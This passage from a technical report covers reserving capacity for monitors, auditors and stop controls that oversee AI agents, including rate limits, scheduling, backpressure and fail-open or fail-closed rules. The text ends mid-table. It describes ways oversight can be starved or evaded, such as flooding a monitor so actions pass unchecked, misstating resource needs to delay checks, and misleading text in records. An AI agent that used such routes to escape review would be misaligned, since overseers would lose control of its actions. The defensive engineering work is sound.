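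Stored results are also useful after a request ends. Suppose a monitor reads an agent's whole trajectory after every action. If the server still holds the results for the first 100,000 tokens, the monitor has to read only the 1,000 new ones, which takes a tenth of a second if it gets a quarter of each step. If agents' requests have pushed those results out of memory, the monitor has to read all 101,000 tokens, which takes 10.1 seconds. It then misses a ten-second deadline even though it had its full share of computing throughout. Keeping these results for 300 agents would take almost 4,000 gigabytes. An operator with many agents could store the results in cheaper memory outside the chip or have the monitor read only recent steps and a summary.

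Recent proposals for model servers differ mainly in how they choose the next request. The priority schedulers described earlier could put a monitor's request first, but the request might still have to wait for memory.

Under fair token accounting, the server counts the tokens it has processed for each user and next serves whoever has the lowest count. Counting requests instead would favour users who send long ones. The server can count a written token as more than a read one, because writing usually takes more of the chip's time. It can also divide each count by a weight to give some users a larger share of capacity. When a user returns after being idle, the server raises that user's count to the level of the others. Otherwise, a monitor that had been idle all night could block the agents for much of the morning.

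With token accounting, as with processor weights, the monitor's share shrinks as the number of users grows. If each of 300 agents counts as a user, that share is tiny, so the server should count all agents as one group. The fair-sharing rule in *Justitia* would probably suit a monitor with long requests, but although the rule limits delays, a check can still miss its deadline.

The third arrangement is a separate server for the monitor, with its own chip or part of one.

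| Arrangement | When agents flood the server | When the monitor is stuck in a loop | When one side is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority queue | The monitor goes next but may wait for memory | Agents may get nothing unless the monitor has a cap | The other side can use all the capacity |
| Fair token accounting | The monitor keeps its share but waits if it needs more | Agents keep their share | The other side can use all the capacity |
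| Separate server | The monitor is unaffected | Agents are unaffected | The idle capacity is wasted |

A monitor that uses a different model from the agents usually needs a separate server. If both use the same model, the best setup for urgent checks is probably a shared server that gives the monitor priority, caps its share of capacity, and reserves memory for it. A separate server makes more sense as the number of agents grows, because there is enough monitoring to keep it busy.

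### Lending the reserve and getting it back

Oversight needs most of its reserved computing capacity only at busy times, so an operator will want to let agents use it the rest of the time. Whether that is safe depends on how quickly oversight can get the capacity back.

A processor's scheduler can lend out unused reserved time within milliseconds. The Linux kernel documentation gives an example with two tasks that each have a budget of 4 units of time in every 8. The first task runs for 2 units and then stops to wait for something. The scheduler does not lend out its remaining 2 units immediately, because the task could wake up a moment later and still be entitled to them. By time 4, the first task has used half of the elapsed time, which is its fair share, so it is no longer entitled to the remaining units. The scheduler then counts only half of the second task's running time against its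 budget, so the second task can run until time 8 and gets 6 units instead of 4. If the first task wakes up after time 4, it starts with a new budget and a new deadline.

How long a monitor waits to get capacity back from agents depends on the resource. A model server can evict an agent's request between two steps, so the monitor waits a fraction of a second. Kubernetes by default gives a pod up to 30 seconds to shut down before killing it. If agents have been using the monitor's accelerator for a different model, the server has to reload the monitor's model, which takes 20 seconds for a 100-gigabyte model at 5 gigabytes a second.

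The wait *W* includes the time to recover the reserve, and *W* plus the working time *S* must not exceed the deadline *D*. If a check takes three seconds and must finish within ten, the operator can lend out only capacity it can recover within seven. Eviction from a model server meets this limit, but shutting down a pod or loading a large model may not. For a weekly audit, all of these delays are acceptable.

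An operator can also lend out part of the reserve and keep the rest idle. If the idle part always has room for one check, that check starts immediately, and its arrival can trigger the server to reclaim the lent part for later checks. This works best when checks arrive gradually. If 20 agents reach a dangerous command in the same second, 19 of their checks have to wait until the server reclaims the lent capacity.

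### Dividing several resources at once

The reservations described so far each cover a single resource. But agents and monitors need resources in different proportions, so splitting every resource equally can waste a lot. Suppose a machine has 24 cores and 96 gigabytes of memory. Each agent needs half a core and 4 gigabytes, while each monitor needs 2 cores and 2 gigabytes. If agents and monitors each get half of the machine, 12 agents use all of their memory but leave 6 cores unused, and 6 monitors use all of their cores but leave 36 gigabytes unused.

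Dominant resource fairness gives a better division. For each user, the scheduler finds the resource of which the user has the largest fraction. That fraction is the user's dominant share, and the scheduler keeps the dominant shares equal while giving out as much as it can. Here the agents' dominant resource is memory, and oversight's is processor time. With a dominant share of *s*, there are 24*s* agents and 12*s* checking programs. They need

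12*s* + 24*s* = 36*s* cores and 96*s* + 24*s* = 120*s* gigabytes

The cores run out first, when *s* reaches 2/3. The machine then runs 16 agents and 8 checking programs, a third more of each than with the equal split. The operator can also give users different weights, so that oversight's dominant share is, say, a quarter of the agents'.

Users do not get more by misstating their needs, because an inflated claim uses up their share sooner and an understated one leaves them short of something every task needs. If the agents' operator claims that each agent needs a whole core, the cores run out when *s* is 1/2, and only 12 agents can run. Claiming 8 gigabytes per agent instead of 4 increases each agent's apparent share of the memory, so the scheduler stops adding agents at nine. If the operator claims 2 gigabytes per agent, the scheduler allots 48 gigabytes for 24 agents, but that is enough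 to run only 12.

In the first case, misreporting still cuts the number of checking programs from 8 to 6. The rule removes the incentive to misreport for a user who wants to run more tasks, but not for one who wants to delay the monitor and is willing to run fewer tasks to do it. The rule does limit the damage, because with two equally weighted users, oversight can always have half of its dominant resource, which is enough to run the same 6 checking programs as under the equal split.

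These results assume that tasks need resources in fixed proportions, that the system enforces each allotment, and that one user cannot pose as several. Coding agents do not fit the first assumption well because their memory use can rise fifteenfold for a second or two. The last assumption fails if every agent counts as a separate user. Dominant resource fairness is therefore more useful for dividing a cluster between agents as a group and oversight as a group than for deciding which process gets memory in the next second.

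### Separate machines

The simplest way to keep agents from using capacity meant for oversight is to run oversight on separate machines. The monitor then has its own processors, memory and accelerators, and a fault in the agents' scheduler cannot affect them. But the operator pays for machines that may often be idle, and neither set of machines can take on the other's work during a busy hour.

A monitor running on separate machines can still depend on shared services, such as the company's login service to start a session, an address directory to find the model server, and a database to look up what an action changed. Shared network devices cut off AWS's monitoring in 2021, and a shared control plane locked out OpenAI's engineers in 2024. More monitoring machines would not have solved either problem.

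An operator can look for such dependencies by following one check from the agent's action to the verdict and listing every service it uses. The operator can duplicate or separate some of these services. For instance, a monitor can keep its own list of addresses, and a stop command can travel over a separate network connection. Other services, such as the database that agents change, have to stay shared because a copy may be out of date.

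The program that records an agent's commands and the program that carries out stop commands also have to run on the agent's machine. If they get no processor time or memory there, the monitor's own machine receives incomplete records and its stop commands have no effect. Both programs are small, so reserving one core and a few gigabytes of memory would often be enough for them.

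## How can monitors and auditors keep access to shared tools?

A monitor with its own machines still has to call services it shares with the agents, such as the company's database or a model run by an outside provider. Many of these services refuse calls above a certain rate, and a refused check can be as useless as a late one. The monitor's operator often can't change the order in which a service handles requests, but may be able to arrange a separate quota, a reserved connection or a different route.

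### One rate limit for everyone

A rate limit is a quota over a short period, such as 1,000 calls a minute. Services often enforce it with a token bucket, in which a token is permission to make one call rather than a piece of text. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second. Each call uses one token, and the service refuses calls while the bucket is empty. In *t* seconds, the service therefore accepts at most *b* + *rt* calls. At 1,000 calls a minute, *r* is about 16.7, so a service with a 50-token bucket can accept 50 calls at once and then about 17 a second.

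A rate limit that allows only small bursts can block a monitor's calls even if the monitor makes few on average. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one request a second, so a short burst can exceed it. A monitor sends bursts whenever many agents reach a risky command at the same time.

Suppose a service accepts 1,000 calls a minute, the agents attempt 1,800 and the monitor attempts 200. If the service refuses calls at random, half of the monitor's calls fail. When the agents resend their refused calls, their attempts rise to 3,800 a minute, and three-quarters of the monitor's calls fail. With separate quotas of 800 for the agents and 200 for the monitor, none of the monitor's calls fail, provided they arrive evenly enough to stay within its rate limit.

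| Arrangement | Agents' calls accepted per minute | Monitor's calls accepted per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Shared limit, agents attempt 1,800 | 900 | 100 |
| Shared limit, agents attempt 3,800 | 950 | 50 |
| Separate quotas, any number of attempts | 800 | 200 |

The agents gain 50 calls a minute by retrying, and the monitor loses the same 50. The monitor could retry too, but its retries would add to the load, and if each attempt has a three-in-four chance of failing, about 24% of its checks would still fail after five attempts.

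Retries can also multiply by accident. If a software library tries each call three times and the agent program around it tries four times, one call can become twelve. OpenAI's *Rate limits* warns about such nested loops and adds that failed requests also count toward the limit. OpenAI recommends waiting longer after each failure, with a small random delay so programs do not all retry at once. This reduces the load only if every agent's software does it, whereas a separate quota protects the monitor even from badly written agents.

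### Does a separate key give a separate limit?

Giving the monitor its own key (the credential it sends with each call) usually does not give it its own usage limit. Anthropic applies its limits to a whole organisation. An organisation can divide its account into workspaces and set limits for each one, but the organisation's limit still applies to their combined use. Anthropic describes all these limits as maximums, "not guaranteed minimums", so the agents can use up the shared limit even if the monitor has its own workspace.

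The operator can reserve capacity for monitors and auditors by capping everyone else. In Anthropic's example, an organisation has 40,000 input tokens a minute and caps one workspace at 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. In the example above, the operator would cap the agents' workspace at 800 calls. If the agents use four workspaces, the four caps together must not exceed 800. A new workspace has no cap until someone sets one, so adding a workspace could undo the reservation. Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* lets a program read and set these limits, so the operator can check them automatically.

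OpenAI sets limits for organisations and for projects within them, but not for individual users. According to OpenAI's *Project rate limits*, an organisation can set a project's limit equal to its own or lower, so the operator would have to cap the agents to leave capacity for the monitor. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, AWS shares capacity across the whole account. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes rate limits that apply to each workspace, so a separate workspace does seem to give the monitor a separate limit.

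Running the monitor on a different model from the agents can also help. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 separate rate limits, while four older Opus models share one. If the agents use Opus 5.5 and the monitor uses Opus 5, the agents can't exhaust the monitor's limit. Periodic audits can often use a provider's batch service, which accepts large sets of requests that can wait. Anthropic and OpenAI limit batch requests separately from ordinary ones.

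However, all of an organisation's models and workspaces usually share one budget. Anthropic's standard tiers have monthly spending caps of $500 to $200,000, and an organisation that reaches its cap loses access until the next month unless it gets a higher cap. If agents spent the whole budget by the 20th, the monitor would be out of service for about ten days. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* describes similar blocks for organisations that reach a hard spending limit or run out of prepaid credit. Retrying does not restore access in either case.

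An organisation with a $200,000 spending cap could limit its agents' workspaces to $180,000 in total and keep $20,000 for oversight. On Anthropic's platform, the agents should not run in the account's default workspace, because a spending limit there may not count or stop some kinds of use, including sessions of Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted agent service.

Monitors that are usually quiet can also run into limits on sudden increases in usage. Anthropic restricts how fast an organisation's use of a model can grow, based on its recent peak, so a monitor might have requests refused when an incident gives it much more to read, even if it is within its rate limit. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes about an hour. The operator should find out how much extra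 the monitor can read at short notice, and not assume that the full rate limit is available.

### Buying capacity in advance

A rate limit lets customers send requests, but the provider may still be too busy to answer them. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers capacity for a particular model beyond the ordinary rate limits, including at peak times. For models older than GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* sells a set number of tokens per minute for at least 30 days. Both are for enterprise customers. *OpenAI Turns AI’s Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* (Curry, 2026) reports on a third product, with commitments of one to three years.

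AWS sells fixed amounts of model capacity on Bedrock as Provisioned Throughput. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a pay-as-you-go option that gives faster answers even at peak times, without reserving capacity for the customer.

These products mainly protect a company from other customers' demand. They protect its monitor from its own agents only if the agents can't use the same reserved capacity. Before paying, the operator should ask the provider whether the company can restrict that capacity to one project or key.

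### Reserved connections in a database

Some databases reserve a few connections for emergencies. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, typically allows 100 connections. PostgreSQL's *Connections and Authentication* explains that the database reserves three for superusers, the accounts with full administrative rights. When only three connections are left, it refuses new ones from anyone else, but an administrator can still log in, see which sessions are causing the trouble and end them.

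The reserve fails if everyone is a superuser. In *superuser_reserved_connections and max_connections*, a mailing-list discussion, an administrator asked for help with a site that kept running out of connections, where every user was a superuser. This is an easily missed reason, among many others, that agents should never have superuser accounts.

Monitors should not have superuser rights, so PostgreSQL offers a second reserve of connections for accounts with a special role that gives no other powers. This reserve is empty by default. In an example in CYBERTEC's *In PostgreSQL 16, a new feature has been added*, an administrator sets it to five, which leaves 92 connections for ordinary users, five for holders of the role and three for superusers. A further role lets an account end other users' sessions. Changing the size of either reserve requires a database restart, so it is too late once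 the agents have taken every connection.

A reserved connection lets the monitor into the database but does not speed up its queries, which still compete with the agents' queries for the processor and disk and may have to wait for locks. Many companies put a pooler, a program that shares a small number of connections among many users, in front of the database. If the monitor uses the agents' pooler, it can be left waiting there while its reserved connections go unused.

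Microsoft's database, SQL Server, has a separate connection that administrators can use in emergencies. According to Microsoft's *Diagnostic connection for database administrators*, it has its own network port and enough reserved resources for simple diagnostic commands. Only one person can use it at a time, so a forgotten session would keep everyone else out. Microsoft advises against running heavy queries on it and recommends setting a short limit on waits for locks, such as two seconds. Even then, the connection or a command to end a session may fail in extreme conditions.

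By default, the connection works only from the server itself and is turned off on clusters. An operator who learns this during an incident may have to restart the database to get in. The connection also requires full administrator rights, so it suits a person who must find and stop a runaway session much better than it suits an AI monitor.

### Disk space for the collector

Agents that fill a disk can stop a collector from writing, even if the collector has plenty of processor time and memory. The common Linux file systems ext2, ext3 and ext4 normally reserve 5% of their space for privileged processes. According to Arch Linux's *tune2fs* manual page (2025), this lets system programs such as loggers keep working after ordinary programs can no longer write. A second reason, given by Ts'o (2005) in *mke2fs options for very large filesystems*, is that a file system slows down when it is nearly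 full.

On a one-terabyte disk, the reserve is 50 gigabytes. A collector that writes 10 megabytes a second would fill that in about 83 minutes, so the reserve only gives the operator time to act. The administrator can assign the reserve to a particular user or group, so the collector can use it without full administrator rights. An agent that runs as the machine's administrator can also use it.

### Priority levels in Kubernetes

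Kubernetes has the most elaborate of these entrances. A faulty program can flood a cluster's API server, the part of the control plane that receives requests. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* describes a feature that sorts requests into levels, each with its own number of "seats". Most requests occupy one seat while the server works on them, but a request for a long list occupies several. When a level's seats are full, further requests at that level wait or fail, but the other levels keep their seats.

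A level can lend unused seats to other levels, up to a limit the administrator sets. If oversight has 20 seats and may lend half, it always keeps at least 10. The server adjusts the loans periodically, so a monitor that suddenly needs all 20 may have to wait for the next adjustment.

The suggested settings do not give monitors their own priority level. Requests from most programs in pods go to one low-priority level, so a monitor in a pod would probably share it with the agents. Commands typed by ordinary users go to another general level. An administrator therefore has to add a rule that sends requests from the monitor's account to a separate level.

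Within a level, the server tries to divide seats fairly among senders. It assigns each sender a few queues from a larger set, so a light sender is unlikely to share all its queues with heavy ones. With 16 heavy senders and eight queues per sender, the chance that they crowd out a given light sender is 36% with 64 queues in total and under 3% with 128. With hundreds of busy agents, the monitor would need a separate level. Kubernetes (2020) also warns that a heavy sender must have a single identity, because otherwise the server treats it as many light ones. A group of 300 agents with 300 accounts would benefit in the same way.

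Requiring a monitor's approval before an action can create a deadlock. Suppose the agents' level has 20 seats, and 20 agent requests hold them all while waiting for the monitor's verdict. If the monitor has to look something up through the API server first, and its own requests belong to the same level, it can't get a seat until one of the agents' requests times out. The monitor's requests should therefore go to a higher level or be exempt from the limits.

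### Routes that avoid the congestion

All of these entrances are on the same service the agents use, and the monitor has to reach them over a network. In Google's 2019 outage, diagnostic tools failed because they shared a congested network. A separate management network has its own cables and switches, and only administrators' machines and a few control programs can use it. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network port. An operator can use it to restart the server or cut its power after the operating system has stopped responding.

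A separate management network can still fail along with the main network if the two share any part. In 2021, AWS had an internal network for its monitoring, but congestion on the devices that connected it to the main network cut off the monitoring data. An operator should check whether the two networks share switches, an address directory or a remote-access service. A second set of cables may cost a small company too much. A reserved share of the ordinary network would be a reasonable substitute, though a fault in a shared switch would disable both the reserved share and the rest of the network.

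Logging in often depends on several services. One checks the password, another sends a code to the person's phone, and a third decides which machines the person may use. Emergency accounts, also called break-glass accounts, don't rely on these services. Each machine or control program uses locally stored data to verify the account, and the organisation keeps the matching key offline, perhaps on a hardware device in a safe. Two devices in different places are better than one, since the person with access to a safe may be away.

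### A stop control that does not depend on the agents' systems

At the company in the first example, the backlog at the model server reached two minutes. A stop command sent through the same queue would also wait two minutes, and the agent could take many more actions in that time. Operators have several ways to stop an agent, and each depends on different systems.

| Method | What has to work | What may continue |
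|---|---|---|
| Send a message that the agent program reads between steps | The message queue and the agent program | The tool call in progress, or everything if the program hangs |
| Freeze or kill the agent's processes | A control program on the agent's machine and a route to it | Jobs the agent started on other machines |
| Withdraw the agent's credentials | The gateway or services that check them | Programs already running on the agent's machine |
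| Cut the machine's power | The management controller and its network | Jobs on other machines |

A stop message lets the agent program finish tidily, so it is a good first choice when there is time. Cutting the power can destroy records that the collector has not yet sent. Withdrawing credentials works even when nobody can reach the agent's machine, but some services accept a credential until it expires without checking whether it has been withdrawn. An agent with a one-hour credential could keep using those services for up to an hour.

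A second way to stop an agent helps only if it still works when the first fails. Suppose each method fails 5% of the time when an operator needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. If both methods also require a login service that is down 1% of the time, the operator can't stop the agent about 1.25% of the time, which is five times as often. Giving at least one method an emergency account that works without the login service removes most of that difference.

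An operator can also require agents to have a permit that expires after one minute. A control program sends a new permit to the gateway each minute, and the gateway blocks the agents' tool calls if none arrives. If the connection between the two fails, the agents lose access to their tools instead of continuing to use them beyond the operator's control. However, every failure of the control program also stops legitimate work, and programs that the agents have already started may keep running.

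### Access for auditors

An auditor rarely needs an answer within seconds, but can lose days waiting for permission to access a database. In many companies someone must approve each request, and that person may be busy or may manage the team under audit. The company can avoid this by granting a standing permission before the auditor needs it. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* lists a built-in role for reading all data, so an auditor does not need a superuser account.

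A read-only copy of the database gives the auditor a route to the data that agents cannot crowd, because they have no accounts on the copy. The auditor's heavy queries do not slow the agents, and an auditor's mistake can't change the original. However, the copy needs its own checks. PostgreSQL does not allow queries on a standby copy if its connection limit is lower than the original's, so an administrator who lowered the limit to save memory could lock out the auditor.

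The main argument against all these arrangements is that anyone who obtains the guaranteed access meant for oversight can use it too. An account that can read every table is valuable to a thief. A key that skips the queue would let an agent get ahead of everyone, and an emergency account could be used to switch off the monitor. An AI monitor adds a further risk, because the records it reads may contain text that misleads it into misusing its access.

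Kubernetes has this problem with its health checks, the requests a cluster uses to confirm that its API server is working. Under the suggested settings, other traffic can crowd them out. An administrator can exempt health checks from the limits, but they often carry no credentials, so a hostile party could then send an unlimited number of them.

Narrow rights limit the damage if someone steals an account used for oversight. The monitor's account can be allowed to read data and use reserved connections but not to write. A separate account can be allowed to end sessions but not to read their data. Someone who steals either one can then do only part of what a superuser could. The organisation should keep the emergency account, which needs broader rights, away from any machine where agents run commands.

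Logging makes misuse of an emergency account easier to detect. Any use of the account should immediately alert people other than the user, which is practical because real emergencies are rare. The account's holder should not be able to delete the log. If the login has to wait for the central log server to confirm each record, an outage of that server will also block the emergency account. The machine can instead store the record locally and send it later, but someone with full rights could alter it before it is sent.

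Emergency access can also break without anyone noticing. Passwords expire, administrators replace machines, and a new firewall rule may close a port. Suppose the access has a 2% chance of breaking each month, and nobody finds out until the next rehearsal. On average, it would be broken about 11% of the time with yearly rehearsals and about 1% with monthly ones. A useful rehearsal has an operator log in and stop a test agent while the machines are busy, because a login that takes five seconds on idle machines may time out under load.

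## What should happen when oversight falls behind?

Even a monitor with reserved capacity can fall behind when agents act faster than it can review their actions. If a group of agents performs 120 actions a minute and the monitor can review 100, there are four ways to deal with the other 20. The collector can drop their records, in which case nobody will ever review them. The agents can carry on while unreviewed actions pile up. The operator can give the monitor a fifth more capacity, which leaves less for other work. Or the agents can slow down to 100 actions a minute.

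The operator should make this choice in advance. Otherwise it depends on the software's default behaviour, and several widely used collectors drop records.

### Losing records or slowing everyone down

Jiang and colleagues compared collectors that record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. Sysdig, LTTng and Linux Audit limit their own use of the machine and drop events they cannot process in time. Other collectors use as much processor time as they need to keep every event. The researchers also built their own collector, NODROP, which works differently from both kinds.

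The researchers tested the collectors by running a program that made system calls very quickly and counting how many events each collector processed. In a separate test on a busy 16-core web server, they checked whether each collector had kept any record of an intruder's connection.

| Collector | Events lost on a 32-core virtual machine | Events lost with the largest possible buffer | Trials, out of 120, that left no record of the intruder's connection |
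|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | 99.6% | 120 |
| Sysdig | 98.5% | 86.1% | 120 |
| LTTng | 71.9% | 49.5% | 107 |
| NODROP | None | Not tested | 0 |

Sysdig lost more events on 32 cores than the 90% given earlier, which comes from the study's summary. On machines with one core, it lost only about a third, because programs there produce far fewer events for its single thread to process.

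A larger buffer, the memory where events wait for the collector, helps only with short bursts. If a core produces 1.6 million 100-byte events a second and the collector removes very few, 768 megabytes fills in about five seconds. The larger buffer also slowed the machine.

Control groups, which gave each application its own share of processor time, did not solve the problem either. Sysdig still missed the intruder in 115 of 120 trials. The application that overloaded the collector had stayed within its share, and the collector handled all applications' events together.

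Another idea is to discard redundant events before the collector stores them. The researchers added a method that removed more than 70% of events but could process only 2,000 a second on each core, while a busy program could easily produce 100,000.

Collectors that keep everything slow other programs. In tests, they slowed three common server applications by up to 59.1% on average. In another web-server test, one application could use up to 80% of the processor time and a second up to 20%. Heavy load on the first did not affect the second when no collector was running, but with a collector that ran one thread per core, the second lost up to 55.6% of its performance.

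The loss reached 83.7% with a collector that paused the running process whenever a buffer was full. Each buffer belonged to a processor core and held events from every program running on that core, so the collector sometimes paused a process other than the one that had filled the buffer.

### Making each process store its own records

NODROP pauses the process responsible. Jiang and colleagues reason that records of what a process did are part of the cost of running it, so the process should pay for them from its own share of the machine. NODROP does this separately for each thread, a sequence of instructions that the operating system schedules as a unit:

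1. The kernel writes each event to a buffer that belongs to the thread that caused it.
2. When the buffer is full or the thread ends, the kernel pauses the thread's own work and runs the record-processing code in its place.
3. That code stores the records using the thread's processor time, and then the thread continues.

For example, suppose a process may use a tenth of a core, which is 100 milliseconds of processor time a second. If it spends 1 microsecond producing each event and 4 storing it, it can produce 20,000 events a second, compared with 100,000 if another process stored them. Storing events leaves it less time to produce new ones, and the other processes keep their nine-tenths of the core.

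NODROP lost no events in any test. It slowed the three server applications by 4.0% on average, however busy the overloading program was. Across eight hardware configurations, applications ran 6.58% slower with NODROP than on plain Linux, which was 6.30% better than with Sysdig.

A separate collector can still add less overhead when the machine has idle cores. In a file-handling test that used only one of 32 cores, NODROP slowed the work by 19.1% and Sysdig by 8.6%, because Sysdig could do its processing on an idle core.

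The record-processing code also runs inside the memory of the program it records, so the program might try to alter it. NODROP puts the code at a random address, gives it its own working memory, and uses a hardware feature called memory protection keys to block access to it while the program is running. Writing records may require more rights than the program has. NODROP grants these rights only while the code runs, and delays any signals to the program until the code has finished.

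### Later collectors and tests on agents

NODROP is hard to use on current machines. Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2025) point out in *No Provenance Left Behind* that it supports only an old version of Linux and needs processors with memory protection keys. On newer versions, it may have to wait at a point where the kernel does not allow waiting, which can freeze or crash the machine.

Venus, a proposed scheduler, instead holds back programs when they produce more events than the collector can process. It has several queues, and programs in the slower queues wait longer between turns. A small neural network assigns each program to a queue based on its recent behaviour and the free space in the collector's buffer. In a demanding file-search test, the collector Sysdig lost 39% of events under Linux's default scheduler, more than 98% under two alternatives, and none under Venus.

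Venus does not guarantee that result. A version trained without information about the collector's state lost 55% of events when the load was heavier than in training. Venus can also slow useful programs that produce many events. In one test, the database Redis received 98% less processor time than under the default scheduler because a busy web server was running in the background. A team whose customer-facing database was slowed this much would probably soon switch Venus off.

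How many events a collector loses also depends on its design. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source systems by creating 50,000 network connections, files or processes and counting how many each system recorded. The four systems that build a graph of how programs and files affected one another lost 90 to 100% of events in most tests. The fifth, eAudit, which writes a plain list of events and leaves the graph for later analysis, lost none.

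CamFlow, one of the four collectors that build graphs, lost about 95% of events in two of the three tests, although Jiang and colleagues had classed it as a collector that adds resources to keep every record. An operator should therefore measure a collector's losses instead of relying on its intended design. Losses also depend on the rest of the machine. Mao and colleagues found that eAudit lost 15% of events in the file-search test under one of the alternative schedulers.

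Recording only the containers where agents run reduces the collector's work. In Houssel and colleagues' process-creation test, recording added 0.45% to processor time when they filtered events before capture, compared with 1.66% when they captured everything and filtered afterwards. However, this approach can miss what an agent arranges for another program to do hours later, outside the agent's container. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling the files an agent writes, so that the collector can connect a later job with the agent that set it up.

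Bao and colleagues, who include some of NODROP's designers, tested their collector on Claude Code. It added 4.5% to the time needed to read and summarise a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured an overhead of 0.2 to 3.5% under an artificial load designed to resemble an agent's bursts of activity. Both collectors added little overhead, but neither team reports how many events its collector lost, so the results don't show whether the records are complete.

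Mao and colleagues' benchmarks suggest which agent tasks are most likely to cause losses. Compiling a large program on all eight cores made about 15,000 file-related system calls a second, and Sysdig lost nothing under any scheduler. The file-search test made about 1.1 million a second. Agents that compile code probably won't overload a collector like Sysdig, because the number of cores limits them, but many agents searching files at once might.

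### Charging an agent for its reviews

The principle behind NODROP also suits monitors that call a language model. An operator can give each agent an allowance of model time and deduct the time used by both the agent's own calls and the monitor's reviews of its actions.

Suppose each agent has 30 seconds of model time a minute. A typical action takes 2 seconds of the agent's model time and half a second of review. The agent can take 15 actions a minute if review doesn't count toward its 30 seconds, and 12 if it does.

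Counting review time against an agent's compute allowance matters much more when the agent is stuck in a loop of very short steps. If each step uses a tenth of a second of model time and only that time counts, the agent could take 300 steps a minute and create 150 seconds of review work. If review time counts too, it can take only 50 steps a minute, which create 25 seconds of review work.

Before the gateway lets an action proceed, it should reserve enough of the agent's allowance to review that action. If an agent could use up its whole allowance first, its last actions would go unreviewed. NODROP avoids the same problem by processing a thread's remaining records when the thread ends.

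The operator should count the resources used for review against the agent's allowance, but keep the monitor's program and credentials on machines the agent cannot control. NODROP, by contrast, runs its code inside the process it records. Reviews of sub-agents should count against the task that started them, or an agent could get more review time by splitting its work. Counting the amount of text reviewed is better than counting actions, because one long script can take as much checking as fifty short commands.

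A team that pays for its agents' reviews has a reason to ask for fewer of them. The people responsible for oversight should therefore decide how much review each kind of action needs, and the team should control only how many actions its agents take.

### Slowing agents to the pace of review

Charging agents for reviews limits how much work each one produces, but together they can still produce more than the monitor can review. Backpressure slows the agents to the monitor's pace.

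In the example at the start of this section, the backlog grows by 20 actions a minute. If the operator allows at most 200 unreviewed actions, the backlog reaches the limit after ten minutes, and the agents must then slow down to 100 actions a minute. The monitor reviews 200 actions in two minutes, so the lag never exceeds that, however long the busy period lasts. Without the limit, 9,600 actions would be waiting after eight hours, and a new one would wait 96 minutes.

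The longest lag equals the backlog limit divided by the review rate. If longer trajectories slow the monitor to 50 reviews a minute, a backlog of 200 actions takes four minutes to clear. The gateway should therefore recalculate the limit from the current review rate. At 50 reviews a minute, it can let only 100 actions wait to keep the lag within two minutes.

Telling agents to slow down when the backlog is full works only if they respond quickly. If the message takes 30 seconds to have an effect, another ten actions join the backlog. If 300 agents each start an action just before the message arrives, the backlog more than doubles.

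The gateway can use tickets to limit the backlog of unreviewed actions. It has 200 tickets, each action needs one, and the monitor returns the ticket when it finishes the review. When no tickets are left, agents must wait, so the backlog never exceeds 200 actions. The gateway can also divide the tickets among 20 agents, ten each, so that an agent stuck in a loop uses up only its own tickets and the others can still act.

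Mao and colleagues criticise fixed limits on a collector's buffer because a high limit can react too late and a low one can slow harmless work. Tickets solve only the first problem, since a limit of 50 would often make agents wait during short bursts that the monitor could have caught up with in a minute or two.

A paused agent that holds a lock can also keep others waiting, including the monitor. The gateway should therefore require the ticket before an agent takes a lock, and let an agent that already holds a lock finish and release it.

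Backpressure does not add review capacity. If the agents would otherwise always perform 120 actions a minute, it permanently reduces their output by a sixth. An operator could raise the limit to 2,000, which would let the agents work at full speed for another 90 minutes, but they would then slow to 100 actions a minute again, with a lag of 20 minutes.

### When a check cannot run

A limit on lag is enough for reviews that happen after the action. When a check must happen before the action, the gateway needs a rule for when no verdict arrives in time. It can fail open and let the action proceed, or fail closed and hold it.

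The main argument for failing closed is that a missing verdict gives no evidence that the action is safe. Failing open also rewards anyone who overloads the monitor, because their next action goes through unchecked. The argument against failing closed is that most actions are harmless, and holding them all can stop a company's work because of a fault in one program. It also lets anyone who floods the monitor stop the agents.

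A rough calculation helps to compare the costs. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *q* the chance that the monitor would catch it, *H* the cost of the harm and *c* the cost of holding the action until the check can run. Holding the action is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, and holding an action costs $1. If the harm would cost $50,000, checking the action is worth $4 on average, so the gateway should hold it. If the harm would cost $100 to repair, checking is worth less than a cent, so the gateway should let it through.

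However, averages from normal days can understate the chance of harm during an overload. If someone caused the overload in order to get an action past the monitor, that chance is much higher than usual. If it were one in 100, checking the $100 action would be worth 80 cents, almost enough to justify holding it.

The operator can also limit how much work stops. If the gateway counts waiting checks separately for each agent, it can hold up only the agent that causes a flood. Containing the flood is harder when it comes from outside, for example when one customer sends thousands of messages that many agents have to answer. The gateway then also needs a limit for each customer.

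Software can fail open even if nobody chose that behavior. Under Venus, for example, Linux returns to its default scheduler if the new one misbehaves. This keeps the machine running, but the collector loses its protection.

A program can also treat a failed check as a pass. On Microsoft's community forum, a customer who had added a list of blocked terms to the content filter for Azure's OpenAI service reported that the filter always returned an error. A program that blocks text only when the filter labels it harmful would then let everything through. The gateway should treat "safe", "harmful" and "no verdict" as three separate results, and alert someone when "no verdict" becomes common.

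The strictest form of failing closed shuts down a whole machine when it cannot store records. This may be right for a machine that handles payments, where an unrecorded transfer could be worse than an hour's outage. On a machine shared by many teams, one agent that fills a disk would stop everyone's work. An administrator must still be able to log in and free space, or the machine cannot start recording again.

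### Deciding by how easily an action can be undone

When a review comes late, the harm depends largely on whether someone can still reverse the action. An operator can therefore set different rules for reversible and irreversible actions.

| Action | If no verdict arrives in time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
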